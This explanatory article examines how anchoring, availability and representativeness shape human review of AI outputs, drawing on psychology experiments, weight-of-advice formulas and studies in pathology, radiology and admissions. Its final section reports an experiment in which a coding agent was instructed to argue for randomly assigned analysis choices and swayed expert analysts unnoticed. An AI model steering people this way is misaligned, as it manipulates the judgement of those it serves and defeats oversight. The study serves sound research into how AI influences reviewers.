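# Anchoring, availability and representativeness in human review of AI outputs

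## What reviewers of AI outputs do and where shortcuts enter

Anchoring, availability and representativeness are mental shortcuts that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in the 1970s. People use them to make judgements under uncertainty. Checking an AI system's work often requires such judgements, because the reviewer seldom knows the right answer in advance or has time to work it out. Companies, hospitals and public bodies rely on reviewers to catch AI systems' mistakes. The shortcuts affect how many mistakes reviewers catch and how many good outputs they spoil.

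*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of review work. It showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. One screen gave 533 as a company's Scope 3 emissions (indirect emissions along the value chain, such as business travel) for 2020, "according to the AI", and asked whether this was correct. The table had 533 in the row for Scope 3 and the column for 2020, with 869 beside it for 2019. The worker had to find the right cell and then check the figure against a short list of rules: it must cover the whole company, be an absolute amount and not a percentage, and be in tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. The researchers wrote the supposed AI answers by hand, imitating errors that language models had made on such tables, so that they knew which answers were wrong.

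Here, a reviewer is a person who labels, audits or approves an AI system's output. The check may be the same in all three jobs, but the verdict is used differently. The workers in this experiment were labelling: their verdicts went into a dataset, and datasets of this kind are often used to train the next model. When a system proposes labels and people correct them, as in this experiment, the work is called pre-annotation. Other labellers pick the better of two AI outputs, and their recorded choice is called a preference label. An auditor would treat the same 533 as one item in a sample and would want to know how often the system gets such figures wrong.

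Approving means deciding whether this one output takes effect, for example whether 533 goes into a published report. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, provides for this job. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from the Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the date this duty starts for the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. An approver's mistake usually affects one case, whereas an auditor's distorts the estimate for a whole system and a labeller's can carry over into a new system.

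### Heuristics, biases and the easier question

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that replaces a hard judgement with an easier one. A bias is a systematic error in one direction, measured against a stated standard. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, illustrated the two with an example from eyesight. People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. This rule has some validity, because distant objects do look more blurred, but it leads people to overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them in good visibility. Relying on sharpness is the heuristic, and the predictable misjudgement of distance is the bias. A reviewer who occasionally misreads a digit, sometimes in the system's favour and sometimes against it, makes errors but shows no bias.

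"Judgment under Uncertainty: Heuristics and Biases" described three heuristics. Under representativeness, people judge how likely something is to belong to a class by how much it resembles a typical member. They guess that a shy, tidy man is a librarian, although there are far more farmers. A reviewer who judges this way accepts an output because it looks like a correct one, and neglects the base rate, which is how common errors are before considering the evidence in this case. Under availability, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and recent or striking examples come to mind most easily. A reviewer may therefore overrate the system's error rate after one spectacular failure, or underrate it if no failures come to mind. Under anchoring, people start from a value they have already seen and adjust it too little, even when the value came from a wheel of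 fortune. A reviewer who sees an AI's answer of 533 before reading the table starts from that number and may adjust it too little.

The 1974 article did not define a heuristic in general. Kahneman (2018), in the online text of his 2002 Nobel lecture, acknowledged this and gave a definition that he and Shane Frederick had since developed, which they called attribute substitution. A person sets out to assess one attribute of a thing (the target attribute) but instead assesses a related one that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute). For example, someone asked what share of long-distance relationships break up within a year may answer according to how readily quick break-ups come to mind. According to Kahneman, such people understand the question but don't notice that they have answered an easier one, and those who do notice revise or drop their answer.

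On the emissions screen, the target question is whether 533 satisfies all the rules for a Scope 3 figure. An easier question is whether 533 is in the right row and column. The results of Beck and colleagues are much what one would expect if many workers settled for the easier question. Workers caught 82% of the errors that came from slips such as confusing two digits, and about 77% of those in which the number belonged to another year or scope. They caught 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the rules, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. In another table, the AI's figure was right, but recognizing this required knowing the two ways of counting Scope 2 emissions (those from purchased electricity), and only 21% of the verdicts on it were correct. These results do not prove substitution, because workers who tried to apply the rules but did not understand them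 would produce the same pattern.

Anchoring does not fit the new definition, as Kahneman pointed out. An anchored reviewer is still answering the original question, but seeing 533 has made one possible answer more accessible than the others. Availability and representativeness are cases of substitution, so a remedy for them may not work on anchoring. Making reviewers tick off each rule in turn might keep them from answering an easier question, but they would still remember the number.

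### Automation bias as the resulting behaviour

Much of the writing on human oversight uses the term automation bias for accepting a machine's output instead of checking it. The term describes this behavior without explaining it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the older experiments and found that automation bias leads to two kinds of error when the machine is imperfect: omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It calls people's preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of automation bias, which suggests that these shortcuts are among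 its causes.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that some researchers treat automation bias as one of the mechanisms behind overreliance, and others count anchoring as a facet of automation bias. An experiment by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), gives a reason to separate anchoring from automation bias. Twenty-eight trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The researchers measured automation bias by how often wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement, and found a rate of about 7%. They measured anchoring by the weight of the AI's estimate in the final estimate, which was close to the weight of the expert's own first estimate. Under time pressure, the AI's estimate gained weight,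 but wrong advice did not overturn correct judgements more often.

The group was small. The weight experts gave the AI was not in itself a mistake, because their estimates improved overall with its help. However, the two measures did not change together, which a single name for both would have hidden.

Factors other than the three heuristics can produce the same behaviour. Beck and colleagues borrowed a framework from survey research, where clerks check codes that someone else has already assigned. It includes saving effort, trusting a source one likes, and expecting a system's answers to follow some logic. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add technical, social and normative factors to the psychological ones. They also find it odd that automation bias is the only psychological bias the AI Act names. Article 14 asks that overseers be enabled to "remain aware"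 of it, but overseers can be aware that they may over-rely on a system without knowing whether the cause is the number on the screen, the polished look of the output or the length of the queue. Laux and Ruschemeier expect the Article 14 duty to be hard to enforce, since for many oversight decisions nobody can establish what the unbiased outcome would have been.

### Gigerenzer's objection

Psychology has an older version of that difficulty. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) objected to the standards Tversky and Kahneman used to diagnose errors and to the heuristics they used to explain them. In his view, they picked a convenient rule of probability and counted every departure from it as a fallacy, without asking what people had reasonably taken the question to mean. He also argued that the heuristics "at once explain too little and too much". They explain too little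 because nobody has specified when or how each one operates, and too much because one of them will fit almost any result after the fact. For example, researchers can attribute neglect of a base rate to representativeness and excessive weight on it to anchoring on the base rate.

Gigerenzer wanted models of the mental steps that were precise enough that a test could prove them wrong. He also held that shortcuts often work well, and cited his own simple procedures, which predict when a person who knows less will draw the more accurate inference. He kept up the criticism for decades, later complaining that researchers had treated departures from rational choice theory as flaws in the mind rather than in the theory (Gigerenzer, 2018).

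Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that they had always called heuristics useful, and that most of the biases in their 1974 article did not depend on any disputed view of probability. For example, estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations can be checked against the actual number. They answered the charge of vagueness by saying that researchers can measure representativeness and so need not define it in advance. In their experiments, one group ranked a list of occupations or fields of study by how well a described person resembled the typical member, another group ranked the same list by probability, and the two rankings were nearly identical. They conceded that they could not fully specify when people use each heuristic, but thought that much good psychology would fail such a test, including the Gestalt rules for how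 the eye groups shapes.

The complaint about explanation after the fact applies strongly to AI review. When a reviewer approves a wrong figure, the anchor, the figure's plausible look or the lack of any remembered failure could each explain the miss. One can test these explanations, as the ranking experiments did, by measuring or varying the supposed cause separately and checking whether the verdicts change with it. The strength of the complaint about standards depends on the task. It is weak for emissions figures, for which experts had already settled the right answers, and much stronger for preference labels, where two careful people may want different things from a text.

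### The error left after review

Where a right answer exists, every verdict falls into one of four cells.

| Reviewer's decision | AI output is right | AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it | Correct acceptance | Missed error |
| Rejects or changes it | Needless correction | Caught error |

Beck and colleagues, who use the same table, call a missed error undercorrection and a needless correction overcorrection. Each rate has its own denominator: missed errors as a share of the wrong outputs, needless corrections as a share of the right ones. Let e be the AI's error rate, m the share of its errors that the reviewer misses, and c the share of its right outputs that the reviewer needlessly corrects. The share of outputs still wrong after review is then

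e·m + (1 − e)·c

This holds if reviewers correctly fix every error they catch and a needless correction turns a right answer into a wrong one. If they get some of the fixes wrong, the true figure is higher.

If a system has an error rate of 5%, 500 of every 10,000 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer who misses 30% of the errors lets 150 through. If the reviewer also needlessly changes 5% of the 9,500 correct outputs, that adds 475 new errors, for a total of 625, or 6.25%, which is worse than leaving the outputs alone. If the reviewer needlessly changes only 1% of the correct outputs, that adds 95 errors, and the total falls to 245, or 2.45%.

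Review lowers the error rate only if c is smaller than e(1 − m)/(1 − e). For the system above, the limit is about 3.7%. For a system that errs 1% of the time, with the same share of errors missed, it is about 0.7%, so the more accurate the system, the fewer needless corrections reviewers can make before review does harm. This also makes it risky to apply results from experiments to more accurate systems, because experiments tend to include many errors so that reviewers have something to catch. In the seven tables that Beck and colleagues scored, four of the AI's answers were wrong. Workers judged about two thirds of the answers correctly. If they repaired the errors they caught, that is a large improvement on a system that errs 57% of the time. But reviewers who misjudged a third of the right outputs and a third of the wrong ones would leave a third of all outputs wrong at any value of e,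 so they would raise a 5% error rate to about 33%.

A pull towards the AI's answer raises m, the share of errors missed, and lowers c, the share of right outputs needlessly corrected. Suppose a more deferential reviewer of the 5% system misses 60% of the errors but needlessly corrects only 1% of the right outputs. The final error rate is 3.95%, compared with 6.25% for a more sceptical reviewer who misses 30% and needlessly corrects 5%. The sceptical reviewer does better overall if a missed error does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a needless correction.

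## How an AI's answer pulls the reviewer's judgement

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 that was rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who had seen 10 and 45 among those who had seen 65. The wheel gave no information about the United Nations, so the 20-point difference came from seeing a different number.

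An AI's answer can anchor a reviewer as the wheel's number anchored the participants, but unlike that number, it usually carries information about the correct answer. A reviewer who moves towards it may be repeating the participants' mistake or taking good advice, and the shift looks the same either way. Telling the two apart requires knowing how accurate the AI and the reviewer are.

### How large the effect is

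Anchoring on factual questions replicates well. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, asked students to estimate quantities such as the population of Chicago. Students who had first considered a low number gave a median estimate of 600,000, and those who had considered a high one gave 5.05 million. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four of the questions in a project that tested 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people. The estimates for Chicago were about 1.03 million and 3 million, a smaller but still large gap. Klein and colleagues told participants that the true figure was above or below the anchor, whereas the original experiment asked them which it was. The anchors in the replication therefore gave participants true but very imprecise information about the answer.

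Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pooled 2,601 effect sizes. The judgements of people shown a high anchor and people shown a low one differed on average by about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for psychology, and the effect stayed large after corrections for unpublished null results. It was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number or measured a different quantity from the one being judged. An earlier version of the paper, *50 Years of Anchoring*, added a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, in which incentives did not change the effect but knowledge of the subject did.

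The evidence that anchors affect prices is weaker. Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in the replication package for *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, repeated an experiment in which an anchor had raised people's bids by 31%. They increased its statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, from 46% to 96%. This time the anchor raised bids by 3.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.4% to 10%, which excludes the original figure and is compatible with no effect. They estimate that experiments on anchoring routinely have less than 30% power. With so little power, an experiment reaches statistical significance mostly when chance has inflated the result, so published effects tend to be too large. However, three of the same researchers had earlier found anchoring among professionals with money at stake. *Behavioral Biases among Producers* (Ferraro, Messer and colleagues,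 2024) reports it in three field experiments with American farmers bidding for conservation contracts.

These results give little reason to worry that a stray number elsewhere on the screen will distort a review. There is more reason to expect the AI's answer to pull the reviewer's judgement, because it is on the right scale, addresses the question the reviewer has to settle, and may well be correct.

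### Two accounts of the mechanism

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2006) explained why the adjustment might stop early. For example, a pathologist estimating the percentage of tumour cells in an image might find any value between 40 and 60 plausible. If she first sees an AI's estimate of 70, she tries lower values until she reaches one she can believe, and stops at 60. If the AI's estimate were 30, she would work upwards and stop at 40. In both cases she ends at the edge of her plausible range nearest to the AI's answer.

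Under the insufficient adjustment model, people with less time should end up closer to the anchor, because they get through fewer steps. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with a total of 898 people. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints set at about half or twice the true length. High hints produced estimates about 1,570 kilometres longer than low ones. Participants with a two-minute limit finished in less than half the usual time, but the hints did not influence them significantly more. In another study, with 368 people, a limit of seven seconds per question cut the average response time from 9.9 seconds to 4.2, again without strengthening the effect. The remaining two studies used unfamiliar response formats in which anchoring was inconsistent or absent, so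 they provide weaker evidence about its cause. Röseler and colleagues would discard the present model but still expect a later version to succeed, partly because people who report their intermediate steps do describe adjusting in one direction.

The rival account concerns memory and attention. Strack and Mussweiler (1997) proposed in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* that considering an anchor brings to mind information that fits it. According to Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, a person first compares the object with the anchor, which activates evidence consistent with the anchor. That evidence is then the easiest to recall when the person makes an estimate, so the estimate drifts towards the anchor. The pathologist would ask whether the image could be 70% tumour, notice the dense clusters that support the idea, and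 still have them in mind when she settled on a figure. Bahník and Strack added that an anchor should have no effect if the question alone would have brought the same evidence to mind.

This account, called selective accessibility, has also done poorly in replications. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, ran five experiments and found no sign of the mechanism. Röseler and colleagues treat the theory as falsified. Harris and colleagues were more cautious because they thought some of the established tests of the theory rested on shaky reasoning. If so, failing those tests is weaker evidence against the theory.

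Anchoring on factual questions is well established, but its cause is not, which makes it hard to derive a remedy from theory. If reviewers stop adjusting away from the AI's answer too soon, they need more time or a reason to continue. If they notice only the evidence that fits the answer, they need to look for evidence against it. Judge-first review, in which reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's, depends less on which explanation is right, because reviewers have no AI answer to start from when they make their first judgement.

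### Weight of advice

Researchers usually measure the pull as the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If the pathologist first estimates 40%, sees the AI's 70% and settles on 55%, she has moved 15 of the 30 points toward the AI's answer, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its answer.

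The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula divides by zero. When the two are close, small movements produce extreme values. For example, a reviewer who goes from 68 to 74 after seeing 70 gets a weight of 3. A reviewer who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight. Researchers often replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this can shift the average and hide how strong the effect was.

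Their own experiment used a normalised version, which divides the distance between the first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer moved towards the advice or away from it. If the pathologist reacted against the AI's 70 by dropping from 40 to 25, the ordinary weight would be −0.5 and the normalised one 0.25, as if she had followed the AI a little. If her first estimate and the AI's were both 40 and she ended at 50 for reasons of her own, the normalised weight would be 0.5, even though the AI had not influenced the change.

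Neither version shows whether the reviewer moved by the right amount. For that one needs a best weight to compare with, and in the simplest case it follows from the accuracy of the two estimates. Assume that the reviewer's errors and the AI's are independent of each other and average out to zero, with variances H for the human and A for the AI. If the final estimate puts weight w on the AI and 1 − w on the reviewer's first estimate, its error variance is

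(1 − w)²·H + w²·A

This is smallest when

w = H / (H + A)

The AI's answer should therefore get more weight the more accurate the AI is and the less accurate the reviewer is. The table compares three AI systems for a reviewer whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, so H is 100.

| Standard deviation of the AI's errors | Best weight on the AI | Final error at the best weight | Final error at a weight of 0.5 |
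|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.8 | 4.5 points | 5.6 points |
| 10 points | 0.5 | 7.1 points | 7.1 points |
| 20 points | 0.2 | 8.9 points | 11.2 points |

A reviewer who always settles halfway between their own estimate and the AI's trusts the accurate system too little and the inaccurate one too much. With the accurate system, the final error is 5.6 points, which is worse than the AI's error of 5 points alone. The final error is 11.2 points with the inaccurate system, whereas the reviewer alone would have been off by 10.

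Reviewers and AI systems often find the same cases difficult, which makes their errors less independent and means each adds less to the other. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight would rise from 0.8 to 1 for the system with a standard deviation of 5, and fall from 0.2 to 0 for the one with 20. In both cases, it would be best to use the more accurate estimate and ignore the other.

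Rosbach and colleagues cite a recommendation that people move about 50% of the way towards good independent advice, and older findings that they typically move about 30%. By the formula, 50% is right only when the adviser and the person advised are equally accurate. Rosbach and colleagues also quote a weight of 0.54 from a study of general practitioners who used an algorithm to assess cancer risk. Without the error rates of both the doctors and the algorithm, we can't tell whether the doctors trusted it too much.

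### The pathology experiment

The experiment by Rosbach and colleagues is one of the few to report both how much weight reviewers gave an AI's advice and how often that advice led them to change a correct judgement to a wrong one. The 28 participants were practising specialists, 25 of them pathologists, and 15 had more than 15 years of experience. The AI, a working cell detector, was highly accurate on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors in both directions on the rest, partly because some images came from sources unlike its training data. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

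Over the whole experiment, the mean normalised weight was 0.51. A regression predicting the final estimate gave similar figures, 0.44 for the AI's estimate and 0.55 for the expert's own. Assistance reduced the average absolute error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

The researchers counted a judgement as correct if it put the image on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, experts switched to the AI's side of this threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, which gives the 7% figure. By this measure, switching did slightly more harm than good, even though assistance made the estimates more accurate on average. Both results are possible because a change in an estimate affects the decision only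 if it crosses the threshold, and even a small change can then alter the treatment.

The 7% is also a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert's first judgement was wrong. Wrong advice could not have overturned a correct judgement in those cases, so the rate among the remaining estimates must have been higher.

Time pressure raised the normalised weight from 0.48 to 0.54. In the regression, the AI's coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the expert's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Wrong advice overturned 19 correct judgements both with and without time pressure, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under pressure and 19.4 without it. This difference is only suggestive, because each group had just 19 cases and a wide spread.

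Rosbach and colleagues interpret the extra weight as stronger anchoring. The experts could equally have been sensible to rely more on the AI, since the countdown also made their unaided estimates worse. If the AI had been as accurate as the unhurried experts, the best weight would have been 0.50 without the countdown and about 0.56 with it, a rise of about the size they observed. This may also be why the result differs from those of Röseler and colleagues, whose participants received crude hints rather than a second opinion worth relying on when short of time.

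The experiment also had no group that made the estimates twice without the AI. An expert who looks at an image again after two weeks will often give a different figure, and since the AI's estimate and the fresh one both tend towards the truth, some of the movement towards the AI would have happened anyway. The same problem affects the most encouraging result in the appendix. The AI's coefficient was 0.74 where its estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first one, and 0.30 where it was further away. Experts may have recognised good advice, but a second estimate that happened to be closer to the truth would also be closer to the AI's in the cases where the AI was more accurate. The experiment shows that experts moved towards the AI, but the figure of 0.51 probably overstates the AI's effect.

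### Whether following the AI is a bias

Rastogi and colleagues (2022) made an influential early attempt to show that anchoring harms decisions made with an AI. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) describes their two experiments and disputes whether the result should be called anchoring. Online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with a simple statistical model's prediction on the screen. The researchers told them that the model was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples to match that figure. In the main task of the first experiment, they reversed eight of the model's 36 predictions, which reduced its accuracy to 58%. Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, and those with 25 seconds were more likely to reject the reversed predictions. Collins notes that the statistical evidence for this was thin and that the experiment was not preregistered.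 He adds that disagreement with the model is an ambiguous measure, because a worker who adjusts too little from an anchor and a worker who accepts the model's answer unless something looks wrong will both agree with the model most of the time.

In the second experiment, the model lacked three facts that the workers could see, such as the student's study hours. It was about 60% accurate, but the workers were again told 85%. Where the model was wrong, people working without it did better than people who saw its prediction. Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence of harmful anchoring. Collins replies that the assisted workers could have avoided the loss only by ignoring the model, and that they had good reason to use its predictions. Where the model was right, the assisted workers did much better than the unassisted ones. Overall performance was about the same in every condition because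 the model was no better than the people.

A short calculation supports him. Suppose a worker is right 60% of the time and a model 85% of the time, with independent errors. The probability that only the model is right is 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34, and the probability that only the worker is right is 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09. The model is therefore right in 79% of their disagreements, and a worker who believes the 85% figure should nearly always defer to it unless something about the student is unusually strong evidence against its answer. If the model is only 60% accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements. The workers' behaviour was reasonable given the accuracy figure they had heard, but the researchers had given them a false figure.

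An organisation that gives its reviewers an inflated figure for the AI's accuracy will get more missed errors, even if the reviewers reason sensibly. Correcting the figure would be a better remedy than training the reviewers to resist anchoring.

If Collins is right that people follow a number because they take it for information, the pull should disappear when they know it contains none. Research on prices, collected in the LessWrong post *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, partly tests this. In a 2003 experiment, business students considered paying a price formed from the last two digits of their social security numbers, and those with higher digits then offered much more for wine and other goods. A replication in Sweden found much the same. In two later experiments, the number came from dice rolled in full view of the participants, and neither experiment found an effect. The dice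 results fit Collins's view, as does the weak effect of random numbers in Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis.

Much of the pull does seem to depend on the number looking informative, but there is evidence that good reasoning can't explain all of it. In a similar experiment in 1999, about a third of Chapman and Johnson's participants said they had thought the digits informative, but the digits predicted those people's answers far less strongly than everyone else's. The dice experiments also switched from buying prices to selling prices, so the dice may not have been the decisive change. And the wheel of fortune influenced estimates even though it looked random to everyone who watched it.

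An experimenter can assign an AI's answer at random so that it carries no information, as a trial in the next section did with AI preferences. Any difference in the reviewers' verdicts must then come from the answer they saw. But reviewers who believe the answer is genuine may still be reasonable in following it. To show that they were biased, the experimenter would have to show that they gave the answer more weight than its accuracy, as far as they could know it, justified.

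### Overriding an AI that is more accurate

Collins thinks the usual problem is the opposite one, and that if the model really had been 85% accurate, the workers would have followed it too little. He cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering 370 effect sizes from 106 studies, which found that people and AI systems together usually did worse than the better of the two alone, except on creative tasks. This result supports his view less than it first appears to, because it averages cases where the AI was better and people overrode it too often or in the wrong places with cases where the person was better and deferred too much.

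In a 2018 forecasting experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants could choose to use a statistical model's forecasts, and were more willing to do so if they could alter them. Collins reanalysed the data for those who chose the model and found that people who could adjust each forecast only within a narrow limit were about as accurate as the model, while people who could change ten of the forecasts made them worse.

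Newer evidence from radiology shows how firmly people can hold to a judgement they have already recorded. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten radiology residents classify 223 breasts on the five-point BI-RADS scale of suspicion. Four weeks later, the residents saw the same images again, together with their own earlier answers and an AI's rating. They changed their classification in 9.7% of the 2,230 readings, and in only 20% of those where the AI's rating indicated high suspicion. They had plenty of room to improve, since their first answers matched the consensus of two experts in only 46.6% of readings. After the AI's help, the figure was 47.6%.

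The residents did become more confident, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 81% of readings, up from 70%. In 325 readings they changed the confidence rating but kept the classification, and in 83% of these they gave trust in the AI as the reason. The AI's rating seems to have reassured many of them about an answer they already had.

It is unclear whether the AI was a better judge than the residents, because Cîrlig and colleagues did not report its accuracy on the five-point scale. The residents also had a reason to prefer their own reading, since they had three-dimensional images as well as the flat ones, and the AI analysed only the flat ones. When they changed a classification, they moved closer to the experts in 131 cases and further away in 80. They also did better on the most important cases. Of the breasts that the experts placed in the top two categories of suspicion, residents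 put 72% there before seeing the AI's rating and 82% afterwards. As in the pathology experiment, nobody read the images twice without the AI, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement was due to the AI.

The residents' earlier answers were on the screen beside the AI's rating, and Cîrlig and colleagues describe the result as reassessment anchored to the first reading. This is a possible drawback of judge-first review, which keeps the AI from influencing the reviewer's first answer but also gives the reviewer an answer of their own to defend. When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, this probably leads to more needless corrections.

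### Anchoring on one's own previous decisions

Reviewers usually judge outputs in a series, and their verdict on one may affect the next. In *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022) looked for this effect in 26,174 decisions by 117 reviewers of applications to an American graduate programme. They trained a classifier to assess each application without using its place in the queue. The longer a reviewer had gone without accepting anyone, the less clearly the classifier's assessment matched the reviewer's next decision. After more than 15 rejections in a row, reviewers became more prone to error.

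The direction of the effect is less clear. Echterhoff and colleagues introduce it with a borderline applicant who gets in because the preceding applicants were weak. This is a contrast effect, in which previous cases push the next verdict the opposite way. But the researchers measured bias as the correlation between the number of decisions since the last acceptance and the current decision, and this was −0.25. Acceptance became less likely as the run of rejections grew, so the verdicts tended to repeat.

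Some of that correlation may have nothing to do with anchoring. The admissions reviewers could read files in any order, and anyone who read the weak ones together would produce long runs of deserved rejections. Strict reviewers also have longer runs and accept fewer people, which creates a negative correlation across the group even if each reviewer judges every file independently. In a second dataset, 90 online workers read product reviews in random order and said whether the product interested them, and the correlation was still −0.22. The random order rules out the bunching of weak items as an explanation, but not differences in strictness.

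Echterhoff and colleagues then tried changing the order in which workers saw product reviews. They measured agreement between the workers' decisions and the star rating given by the person who wrote each review. Agreement rose by about 7% when an algorithm chose the next review according to the worker's previous decisions, and by 3% when strong and weak items simply alternated. The results show that order affects verdicts, but they are weaker evidence that reordering makes verdicts more accurate, because the writer's star rating is an odd measure of whether somebody else ought to be interested in the product.

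Reviewers of AI outputs usually accept many in a row, because most are right. At an error rate of 5%, the average run of correct outputs between two errors is 19. If verdicts tend to repeat, reviewers are more likely to miss the error that ends such a run. If contrast with earlier outputs has the stronger effect, they are more likely to make needless corrections to a mediocre but acceptable output that follows many excellent ones. A long run of good outputs is also evidence that the system is reliable, so a reviewer who didn't know the error rate beforehand can reasonably relax somewhat.

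Reviewing items in batches does not necessarily weaken the pull of each AI answer. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) had participants compare thirteen objects with thirteen random numbers on the same scale, and only later estimate each object's value. Each number still pulled the estimate for its own object, despite the comparisons in between. A reviewer who skims a page of AI answers before starting work may therefore be anchored on each item by the AI's answer to it.

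## Experiments in which reviewers saw wrong or arbitrary AI answers

In some experiments, researchers randomly choose which of two options the AI recommends. The recommendation then carries no information, so people who follow it much more than half the time must have some reason other than its quality. In others, researchers plant a mistake in the AI's answer, so following it makes people less accurate. Most of these experiments found large effects, but they measured different things, and following the AI was not a mistake in the most striking recent one.

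### Recommendations decided by a coin

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts worked in causal inference, which estimates what a programme or treatment changed. Each spent about an hour on the task with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, which also ran the study. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to roll the service out to all farms or discontinue it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worth keeping.

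*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices the analysts faced before making a recommendation. They could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost. They could compare how farms changed over time or compare their statistically adjusted productivity levels. They could estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership, and could weight farms equally or by production. According to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, each choice could shift the estimate by several percentage points, so the choices largely determined whether the service passed.

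For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent was instructed to make the best honest case for that option, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flip or the instructions. They sided with the agent in 86% of the choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The rate was lowest (81%) for the choice of which farms to cover and highest (92%) for the choice of how to measure productivity.

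The coin also makes it possible to estimate how many choices the agent decided. An option's share of the choices was 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin determined 72 of every 100 choices. The other 28 would have been the same either way, and about half of those matched the agent's side by chance, so about 86 of every 100 choices (72 + 14) matched it in total.

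Neither option was wrong, so the 86% is not a rate of missed errors. An analyst who thinks two methods are about equally good loses nothing by taking the one the agent suggests. Any harm would be to the board, because the result it gets depends on a coin flip when it wants an expert's judgement.

The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured a rollout, 54% of analysts recommended one, compared with 36% when it opposed one. The estimated effect was 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069. That implies a 95% interval from about −1 to 35 points, which is consistent with no effect or a large one. The researchers think analysts had little left to judge by then, because each analyst's estimate was already above or below the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned sides on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out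 or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. If that result holds up in a larger sample, somebody who reviews only the final recommendation will miss most of the agent's influence, because it came through the earlier choices.

The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, as the German site KIberblick notes in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). Registering late allows early results to influence which analyses are treated as the main ones. That is very unlikely to have produced a gap as wide as 86% against 50%, and the effect on the recommendation remained non-significant in the registered analysis.

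Afterwards, a questionnaire asked the analysts why they had chosen each option over the other, without letting them look back at their conversation with the agent. 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A person asked why yield per hectare is the better measure will naturally give the argument and leave out where it came from, so these results do not prove unconscious influence, although press reports said they did. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. The answers do show that a written justification is a poor record of how much an AI contributed, which is a problem for any organisation that audits its reviewers by reading their reasons.

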